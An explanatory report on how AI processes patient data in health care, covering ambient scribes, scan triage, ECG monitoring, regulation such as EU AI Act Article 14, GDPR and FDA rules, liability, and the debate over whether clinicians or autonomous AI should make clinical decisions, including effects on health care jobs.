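# Human oversight and health care jobs when AI processes patient data and informs clinical decisions

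## What AI does with patient data and who checks it

Hospitals, insurers and medical researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) to process patient data such as clinicians' notes, scans, laboratory results, heart tracings, recordings of consultations and bills. Some of the software classifies or predicts, for example by marking a suspicious area on a scan or estimating the chance that a patient will get worse. Software that gives a clinician a finding, risk score or recommendation about a particular patient is called clinical decision support. Other products use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can summarise records, answer questions and draft notes. Scribes, medical coders, monitor technicians and other staff used to do much of this work, so the spread of AI affects both how much control people keep over decisions about patients and how many staff a hospital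 employs.

Human oversight means that people can understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does, and have the time and authority to do so. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to give someone the job of oversight and train that person for it.

### One patient's data, step by step

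Many clinics now use an ambient scribe, AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A few years ago, the doctor would have typed the note during or after the visit, or a human scribe in the room would have written it. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe the routine at their Amsterdam hospital, OLVG. The doctor asks for consent, taps a phone that serves only as a microphone, and talks with the patient as usual. Afterwards the phone uploads the audio, speech recognition turns it into text, and an LLM drafts a structured note. The draft appears in the electronic record within 15 to 60 seconds, sometimes with suggested orders. The software can also use the patient's chart, so if a patient mentions a "diuretic", the draft can name the furosemide 20 mg on their medication list.

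The cardiologist checks and signs the draft, and remains fully responsible for its contents. Meijer and de Jong found mistakes that no human scribe would make. One draft changed the stomach drug pantoprazole to *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and another advised continuing chemotherapy because a patient had described an earlier cancer. Specialists often sign a junior doctor's note after a quick scan, but the two cardiologists concluded that this is unsafe with AI drafts and that every line needs reading.

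One reason is that turning a transcript into a record takes judgment about what matters clinically and what can safely be left out, as *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, explains. *Beyond human ears* adds that a microphone misses what a human scribe in the room might see, such as a patient's visible distress. Clinicians' corrections reflect this. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders compared drafts and final notes from 200 encounters and found that orders for tests and procedures drew the most edits (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Wording and style drew far fewer. Systematic checks of the drafts are much more limited. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that during a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians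 produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and formally evaluated 356 of them for wrong inclusions, omissions, invented content and bias. The physician who signed the note was the only safeguard for the other 95%.

The signed note then goes to billing. A medical coder traditionally reads it and assigns the standard diagnosis and procedure codes that determine what the insurer pays. Software can now propose those codes from the text for a coder or the clinician to accept or change, though some products bill routine cases without that review. Billing also affects how clinicians edit the note. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians who faced more billing and legal scrutiny said they spent more effort correcting errors and restoring missing details.

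Some weeks later the patient faints, hits her head and has a CT scan. Without AI, a radiologist or an emergency clinician checks the scan for bleeding. In Gaube and colleagues' worked example of this case, an AI tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and the clinician reviews the flags, interprets the images and decides what to do. A senior radiologist also audits diagnoses, a clinical safety officer watches for drift (a change in the tool's accuracy over time), and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. These slower checks matter because someone correcting one report cannot tell whether the same mistake is recurring in other people's reports.

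The hospital admits her and puts her on telemetry, the continuous monitoring of heart rhythm. At many hospitals, a technician watches the tracings from a central station. Mercy Health's *Telemetry Tech*, a job advertisement for a hospital in Springfield, Ohio, lists the duties as interpreting the monitors, reporting and documenting changes in rhythm, and supporting the nurse. The job is hard to do well. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) reports that a single technician or nurse may watch numerous patients across several units, and that staff stop reacting to alarms because only 10–20% require any intervention. The review cites 98 serious alarm-related events in a US accreditor's database between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal. Any comparison with AI has to use that record as the baseline, rather than an ideal human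 watcher.

*Investigating the Efficacy of AI-Powered Innovations in ECG Analysis* describes how AI can read the waveforms as they arrive and alert staff to an abnormal one. The bedside nurse is often the one who then checks the alert. Drawing on local coverage, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* that the Springfield hospital is phasing out its telemetry technicians in favour of technology that sends data directly to caregivers. Wilkins calls this technology AI, while the hospital's spokesperson referred to it as upgraded monitoring technology.

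At home, the patient wears a heart recorder for two weeks. Technicians normally annotate such recordings beat by beat before a physician sees them. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model called DeepRhythmAI could take over that step. The model and a team of 167 certified technicians both annotated the same 14,606 recordings, and panels of cardiologists judged a sample of 5,235 rhythm events. The technicians missed a critical rhythm disturbance in 44.3 of every 1,000 patients, and the model missed one in 3.2. The model raised more false alarms, 12 per 1,000 days of recording, compared with 5 for the technicians. Some of the authors work for Medicalgorithmics, the Warsaw company that developed the model, but the gap in missed cases is large and the cardiologists set the standard.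 In the arrangement the study proposes, a physician confirms only the episodes that the model selects, and no health professional looks at the rest of the recording.

Suppose the cardiologist now recommends a treatment that needs prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval before it will pay. Clinic staff have long assembled the records and filed the request, and nurses and physicians at the insurer have compared it with the coverage rules. Clinics can use AI to draft the request, and insurers can use it to compare the request with the rules. Clinic staff check the draft, and a clinician at the insurer may review the cases that the software does not approve. Whether the clinician's review is more than nominal is disputed. Nominal review is human review that a rule requires or a form records, but that is too brief or constrained to change the result.

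The last example is recruiting patients for a trial, for which research nurses and coordinators used to check charts against the eligibility criteria. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes a scheme in which AI screens the records and lists candidates, and a researcher then reviews them in light of each patient's general health, history and other medicines. The problem is the same as with the heart recorder, because a researcher who sees only the list cannot notice a suitable patient the software left off.

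### Degrees of human control

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. For example, an AI scribe's draft becomes the final note only when the clinician signs it.

With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person monitors it and steps in to handle exceptions or to intervene afterward. For example, pacemakers and other implanted heart devices send clinics more data than staff can comfortably read. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes an algorithm that sorts these transmissions into "safe", "caution" and "critical". Staff concentrate on the last two groups.

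Autonomous AI produces output that takes effect for a patient without a clinician approving that case. In automated insulin delivery, for example, a controller reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the pump day and night. A clinician helps choose the settings beforehand and the patient can intervene, but nobody approves each dose.

The categories overlap. An on-the-loop system is autonomous in every case that no clinician opens, and a single product can belong to two categories. Under the proposed arrangement, DeepRhythmAI would have a human in the loop for the episodes it flags but not for the hours it does not flag. Asking who approves a given output is therefore more useful than labeling a whole system.

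Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching the degree of human control to the risk. Where an error could do serious harm, a person would be "in the loop," approving the AI's decisions. Where the stakes are low, such as when processing reports of non-serious side effects in a trial, a person would be "on the loop," monitoring the system and stepping in if needed. They concede that approval takes time and that the delay can be dangerous in an emergency.

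### Formal authority and effective control

A radiologist who may overrule the AI on a head CT has formal authority, but to have effective control she also needs information, time, competence and the practical power to overrule it. She needs the images themselves, the patient's history and some idea of where the tool tends to fail, as well as enough minutes per scan to form her own view. She must be able to spot a small bleed that the software missed, which an emergency doctor covering at night may find harder than a specialist would. Her correction also has to change what happens next. For example, if the tool has already moved the patient down the queue, she must be able to move her back up.

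Philosophers and computer scientists have made similar lists. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has four things:

- causal power, the ability to influence the system and its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of the possible interventions;
- self-control, which a person in the middle of a seizure, for instance, lacks;
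- fitting intentions, meaning the will to do the job.

They admit that "sufficient" is vague, and that the same review can be effective in one setting and useless in another. Time is not on the list, but a reviewer needs it both to gain the knowledge and to act. The last condition, good intentions, is easy to overlook. An employer cannot create them directly, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that motivating, satisfying work makes them more likely. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can do the opposite by rewarding reviewers for quickly accepting whatever the AI produces.

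In their view, the worst arrangement makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, illustrates this with Susan, a fictional nurse who is a composite of real nurses' experiences. Susan spends part of her night shift looking for errors in AI-generated summaries and orders. She is working that shift only because she could not find anyone all week who was able to override the AI scheduling system.

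Oversight can fail even when reviewers have the means to check a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. It gradually threatens oversight, which depends on the reviewer's competence.

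### What can happen to staff

When AI takes over a task, there are four possible outcomes that require different evidence, although people most often picture someone losing a job.

The tasks within a job may change while the job remains, as with the Amsterdam cardiologists, who type less and proofread more. An employer may also reassign people, for example by moving a telemetry technician to bedside work, leave a post unfilled, for example when a coder retires, or lay people off. When a post is left unfilled, no one is dismissed, so the loss shows up only in staffing figures. Displacement is the loss of a job or post because its tasks have been automated. It covers layoffs and unfilled posts caused by automation, but not reassignment or a change of tasks.

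It is often hard to establish whether AI caused a layoff. In July 2026 the New York State Nurses Association, a union, said that the Montefiore hospital system in the Bronx had laid off 12 experienced nurses to replace them with AI software, as the Bronx Times reported in *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*. Montefiore denied to The Real News Network that it had replaced workers with the software, Datavant, and called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading".

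### Where opinion divides

The American College of Physicians holds that a clinician must have the final say and that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the health executive Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla quote and reject that line in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), a JAMA article that Khosla Ventures hosts on its website. They argue that for cognitive work such as diagnosis, AI alone is likely to give better care than a physician, with or without AI. Medical Economics noted that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Nurses' unions and researchers such as Wells and Park hold that AI is taking jobs and control from health workers. Mills Rodrigo reported that National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, wants hospitals to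 have more nurses instead of more technology.

Part of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. A clinician's final say protects patients only if clinicians catch the AI's errors, do not overrule it when it is right, and keep the skill to tell the difference. They also need the time and authority to review its output properly rather than just sign off on it. The case for efficiency depends on how many hours AI saves after subtracting the time spent checking its work. The claim about jobs depends on whether employers have given those hours to patients, filled them with more work, or cut posts.

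## The case for giving a clinician the final say

The American Medical Association (AMA), the American College of Physicians (ACP) and the World Health Organization (WHO) all hold that AI may advise on a patient's care but that people should make the decisions. Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) reports that 81% of doctors in a March 2026 AMA survey said they used AI in their work. Doctors mostly use it in a supporting role. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that, among physicians who use AI, 39% use it to summarise research or standards of care, 30% to draw up treatment plans and 17% to help with diagnosis.

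### What the three organisations want

*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints the AMA's current policies alongside a proposal to the association's private-practice section. Under those policies, with few exceptions, "there generally should be a qualified human in the loop", and that person must be able to intervene or override the AI. The greater the possible harm, the earlier in the patient's care the physician's judgment should come in. On that principle, a physician would weigh a recommendation for chemotherapy before it shaped the treatment plan, but could review a flu vaccine reminder at the next visit.

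The AMA uses "qualified human" to mean a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. This rules out a doctor who could not read a scan without AI, as well as nurse practitioners, even in the many US states that let them diagnose and prescribe independently. The policy therefore protects physicians' place in the medical hierarchy as well as protecting patients.

At their June 2026 meeting, American Medical Association (AMA) delegates adopted the position that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and opposed its use as a substitute for physician review when insurers decide what to cover. They also said that autonomous and semiautonomous tools must work at the direction of the treating physician, and that developers must supply auditable data on the tools' safety and efficacy (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency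 and quality are musts*). The AMA has since adopted a policy that AI should not be licensed as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*).

The ACP, which represents internal medicine specialists, set out its position on AI in a June 2024 policy paper. According to Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024), the paper's central recommendation is that AI should enhance human intelligence, not supplant it. The ACP also expects AI to help with some of health care's existing problems.

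The WHO's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, takes a broader position than the AMA. The first of its six principles, protecting human autonomy, calls for humans to remain in control of health care systems and medical decisions. Because the principle refers to humans rather than physicians, a nurse or midwife could fill the role. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, interprets the principle as requiring AI to preserve clinicians' capacity for independent judgment, which involves more than having them sign off at the end.

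### Why a clinician should decide

Clinicians often know things about a patient that aren't in the record. Suppose software recommends a blood thinner for an 82-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat. Her records support the recommendation, but her doctor has just watched her struggle to get out of a chair and has learned that the daughter who used to sort her pills has moved away. A fall while taking the drug could cause a serious bleed. The doctor may still prescribe it, but only after talking with her about whether she fears a stroke more than a fall.

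In August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a list of physicians' responsibilities, which Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) describes as enduring. Clinical judgment is prominent among them. Southwick quotes the two groups as saying that physicians must make decisions that reflect "each patient's unique circumstances, preferences, and goals". Replying to the JAMA article by Emanuel and the Khoslas, AMA chief executive John Whyte similarly argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

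This argument is stronger for choosing treatments than for reading scans. A radiologist who has never met the patient usually works from the images and a short referral, and software can use both. Asking the patient the right questions could also add some of the missing knowledge to the record, and Emanuel and his co-authors argue that AI already gathers information from patients at least as well as doctors do.

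Patients also deserve a person who is accountable for the decision. A physician can explain a choice to a grieving family, and a licensing board can discipline her for it. Gitau argues that authority and accountability should therefore stay with the same clinical expert. Emanuel, who expects autonomous AI to arrive soon, concedes that nobody has settled who will be responsible when it makes mistakes.

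The AMA's own policies complicate this argument. They require developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for its failures and to carry insurance. If that arrangement works, a patient harmed by the software could get compensation even if no doctor had approved its output. Patients would still need an explanation and someone whose professional standing depends on getting the decision right, but a hospital could provide at least the explanation by naming a doctor to answer for the system as a whole.

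AI also fails in ways that clinicians do not expect from a colleague. The AMA's Council on Science and Public Health points to opaque reasoning and confabulation, in which the model invents content. Gitau gives an example from the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A pathologist counts plasma cells in a bone marrow sample, and a diagnosis requires at least 10% of the cells to be abnormal plasma cells from a single clone. A model might give a borderline cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being a precursor B-cell, but many systems would report only "plasma cell". A colleague would probably have mentioned the doubt, which matters because the next step may be chemotherapy.

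High overall accuracy can hide serious failures. Plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the sample at first assessment. If they make up 5%, a program that recognised none of them could still classify 95% of the cells correctly. A good average can also hide poor results on plasmablastic cells, an unusual-looking variant. These cells are most common in aggressive disease, where the classification matters most for treatment.

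Gitau acknowledges that trained pathologists disagree about these cells often enough to change some diagnoses, and that the model learns from their disputed labels. One of his remedies is to let the model abstain and pass doubtful cases to an expert. That would justify human judgment on the hard cases, but not necessarily on every case. This approach would also depend on confidence scores that reliably identify the hard cases, and Gitau notes that modern neural networks in medical imaging tend to be overconfident.

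The last argument concerns trust and consent. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte doubts that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. In the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Philip Bernard, who chairs the association's committee on health technology and AI, predicts that replacing physicians' decisions with those of autonomous agents would break down the patient-physician relationship. On consent, AMA policy requires doctors and institutions to disclose AI that affects medical decisions or access to care, and to let patients request further review by a licensed clinician.

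In a survey by Sermo, a network for doctors, 99% said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none said that AI should manage routine decisions without oversight, according to eMarketer. But doctors have a stake in the answer, and the argument is about patients' trust. Better evidence comes from Emanuel, an opponent of the argument, who told Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. Consent is a weaker reason to give clinicians the final say. It requires that patients know what role the AI plays and can refuse it, and some well-informed patients might prefer the machine.

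### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law turns part of this position into duties for developers and hospitals. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which in medicine include software that triages emergency patients and AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale.

Its first paragraph requires developers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The third requires safeguards to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer either builds them in or specifies them for the hospital to put in place.

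The fourth paragraph is the most concrete. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

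For the AI that reads head CTs, this would mean telling the radiologist which kinds of bleed the tool tends to miss, warning her against relying on it too much, explaining what a probability score does and does not mean, and giving her a way to reject a flag or switch the tool off.

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely by biometric features, such as face recognition, and with exceptions. No such rule exists for medical AI, so Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output, and a hospital could comply with a human on the loop if that suited the risk. The Act demands less here than the AMA does. It leaves staffing largely to Article 26, which requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,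 training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in its Annex III, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Makers of AI-based medical devices do not yet have to comply under either timetable. The original date for emergency triage software has passed, so the duties would already apply to it without the postponement.

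### The right concerning solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right would plausibly apply if an algorithm refused a patient an operation with no human involved.

The right has exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. The rule is stricter for decisions that use health data, which require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.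 Article 22 therefore does not reserve the decision for a clinician, because a patient can agree to let software make it.

The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, expect most AI systems to fall outside it because some person takes part. An organisation could then escape the rule by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap with guidance that token review does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further by holding that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on the score. The same reasoning could extend to a hospital risk score that staff almost always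 follow, although the case concerned lending.

### How the FDA uses the clinician's review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

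- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's chart or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets that professional examine the reasons for its advice, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Under the fourth condition, a program's legal status depends partly on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. If a program suggests three antibiotics and shows the guideline, the patient's kidney results and the allergy that excluded a fourth drug, the doctor can follow the reasoning and disagree with it. A program that gives only an unexplained warning that the patient is deteriorating leaves her nothing to check, and the FDA would treat it as a device. The agency would also treat software for urgent decisions as a device, because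 a clinician in an emergency has too little time to review the reasons.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance somewhat, saying it would generally not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. This change doesn't help AI that reads scans, because it fails the first condition and remains a device no matter how clearly it explains its reasoning.

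For software that qualifies, the FDA relies on the clinician's check instead of examining the product's accuracy before sale. This makes sense if clinicians examine the reasons for the software's recommendations. But clinicians in a busy clinic may rarely do so even though they can, and when they don't, nobody has checked the recommendation for that patient.

### Who pays when the AI is wrong

Under US malpractice law, physicians are liable if they fail to give the care that a reasonable physician would have given in the same circumstances and that failure injures the patient. The same test applies when a physician uses AI. eMarketer notes that liability rules generally assume doctors keep exercising independent judgment when they use it. Doctors therefore risk a claim if they give substandard care because they followed a wrong AI recommendation, or if they overrule a correct one without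 good reason. If they overrule a wrong recommendation, the patient usually suffers no injury and so has no grounds for a claim.

Courts have had few chances to apply these principles to AI. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, had to rely largely on older cases about ordinary software. Experiments with mock jurors give some indication of how real jurors might decide, although reading a short scenario is much easier than sitting through a trial.

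*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults, acting as mock jurors, read about a patient who came to harm after treatment. The case varied by whether the AI had recommended standard or nonstandard care and whether the physician had accepted the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care offered no comparable protection. Participants seemed to give weight to both ordinary practice and the AI's advice.

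In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too and 56% if the radiologist had used no AI. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms weakened the effect. Dismissing a flag is therefore legally riskier for a radiologist than using no AI, which gives her a reason to order another test even when she believes the flag is wrong.

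The hospital and the developer may also be liable, but it is unsettled in the US whether a patient who sues a software company can rely on product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made some claims easier to prove.

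### The reviewer who takes the blame

Critics argue that giving clinicians the final say can make them responsible for a system they do not control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its owners.

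A hospital chooses the software, a company sets its thresholds, and managers decide how many cases each doctor must clear in an hour, but when an error gets through, the doctor's signature is on the record. US civil rights rules on discriminatory algorithms also require physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from these tools, as the AMA notes in its AI principles. A doctor can hardly do this case by case, because a slight tendency to recommend specialist care less often for one ethnic group appears only across thousands of patients.

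Deskilling would put clinicians in a worse position. Gitau points out an irony in his own field. Developers build AI partly because expert pathologists are scarce and overworked, but pathologists who then see fewer routine samples may become less able to spot the AI's mistakes, while remaining answerable for the result.

### A phrase that often lacks a meaning

The phrase "human in the loop" often reassures people without specifying what the human does. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They quote a typical definition that requires human input only "at some level", which a single click would satisfy.

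They trace part of the confusion to the metaphor of being "in the loop." Early work on remotely operated machines involved a real loop, in which sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back, and a person could sit between the two. Most decision software has no such circuit. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. A doctor who receives a copy of an AI's decision is in the loop in this everyday sense but has no control over the decision.

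Wilson and colleagues suggest asking who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. The AMA's policy covers the first question fairly well because it defines the qualified human, and it requires that this person be able to override the AI. It gives much less detail about how long a review should take or how often reviewers should change the result. Wilson and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Ben Green, who warns that policies of this kind can create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. Green was writing about government agencies, but a hospital uses the same loophole when it buys weak software because a doctor will check it.

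### How the defenders reply

Defenders of human oversight accept much of this criticism and conclude that oversight needs better design. Gaube and colleagues propose judging it by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. They distinguish three levels of oversight. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. At the second, a person detects wrong outputs and overrides them. The hardest level is synergy, in which people rely on good outputs and correct bad ones so well that the combination does better than either alone. A hospital that promises "a human in the loop" can then say which level it means and measure whether it achieves it.

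Gitau wants to build active review into the software. The software would display a confidence level and reasons for each recommendation, require the pathologist to explicitly confirm it before it entered the record, and make disagreeing easy. Errors found in audits would be reported to the developers. Hospitals would also have to deliberately maintain pathologists' skills, even where the AI could handle the full caseload. These measures would take up time that many hospitals bought the AI to save.

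To address the problem of blame, the AMA wants to move liability towards whoever can prevent the harm. Under its policies, an employer or insurer that makes doctors use an AI system, and so prevents them from reducing its risks, should bear the liability. A company that imposes a gag clause to hide flaws should be liable for the harm that follows. Physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. The AMA has since proposed a broader framework for clinical AI liability. Courts do not have to follow these proposals, which come from a doctors' association.

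They are also hard to reconcile with the argument that patients deserve a person who answers for the decision. A physician who has the final say but is not liable when the software misleads her may answer for less than patients expect. Under the most defensible version, she is responsible for what she could see and judge, such as the patient in front of her and a recommendation that made no sense, while the developer and the hospital are responsible for faults that only they could find.

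The AMA has made its position more conditional. In October 2026 it issued a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Its central idea, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA*, is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. Whyte had hinted at something similar in August, when he said, "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop" (also quoted in Advisory Board, 2026). If AI can earn authority this way, the clinician's final say is a default that good enough trials could displace, task by task. Emanuel and his co-authors believe that AI is close to meeting that test for much of diagnosis and treatment, and that a human check will then make care worse.

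## The case for letting AI decide alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla limit their JAMA essay to cognitive work, such as taking a history, choosing tests and adjusting medicines. They accept that surgery and childbirth still need human hands. In the opening, which Khosla Ventures reprints, they disagree with the medical associations and with Robert Wachter. Wachter predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that physicians aided by AI will provide the best care and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class".

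Their argument has three premises:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill.
3. Where AI alone consistently does better than people alone, it also does better than people and AI together. A person who is there to correct the AI's errors is therefore likely to make the results worse.

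They conclude that AI alone may soon give the best care in these five tasks. Epocrates quotes them as saying this is "unsettling but seems probable". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

### How good the evidence on the five tasks is

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from giving AI and physicians the same cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main studies. In one, Google's AMIE, an LLM system built for medical conversations, was compared with physicians in 159 simulated consultations. Physician judges rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for the human doctors. For reviewing symptoms across the body, the figures were 88% and 35%. The consultations took place by text chat, which suits an LLM better than doctors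 who are used to seeing their patients.

In another study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302 cases. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator was tested on 56 difficult cases and had to order tests within an $8,000 budget. It made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The physicians in this comparison had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, all of which a doctor would normally use for a difficult case.

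In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial had only 32 participants. Some of the gain probably came from more frequent adjustments, since software can change a dose every few days while a clinic waits for the next appointment, but patients still benefit from those faster changes.

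These studies make the first premise plausible for diagnosing written cases, and the doctors' handicaps don't easily explain such wide margins. Most of the research tested models that predate the reasoning models of late 2024, so it may understate what AI can do now. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also cite a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, for example at diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes) and at handling cases with atypical features. LLMs can still behave unpredictably when researchers try to trip them up.

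Two of the four authors, the Khoslas, have a financial interest in the conclusion through their ties to Curai Health and to OpenAI, which makes o3. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla also discloses an investment in a primary-care start-up that his son co-founded, where doctors supervise AI assistants. The family therefore has money in the hybrid model that the essay expects AI alone to overtake. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the authors chose, but they don't make the studies wrong.

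### Whether adding a person makes the AI worse

The third premise is the surprising one, and it relies heavily on a meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

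On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did better than people working alone, so the AI generally helped the people, but the people generally did not help the AI enough to justify their involvement. Combining the two improved on the better one's performance when people outperformed the AI, but lowered it when the AI outperformed people. Losses appeared in decision-making tasks, which include most clinical review, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

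The meta-analysis supports the essay, but less directly than it might seem. According to Medical Economics, at least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, but a large majority may not have been. Few experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance, so the average is weak evidence about a hospital that sends only selected cases to a doctor.

The essay's other main support is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone or than the stronger of the two partners. This evidence is closer to hospital practice, but it is weaker than the third premise requires. If physician oversight adds nothing, a hospital might drop it to save money, but the finding does not show that oversight harms patients.

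Emanuel and his co-authors give two reasons a reviewer might do harm. One is algorithm aversion, which about 75% of studies on the subject have found and which is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, which researchers have reported among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. Physicians may also gain little from a good tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases while physicians with access to it scored 76%.

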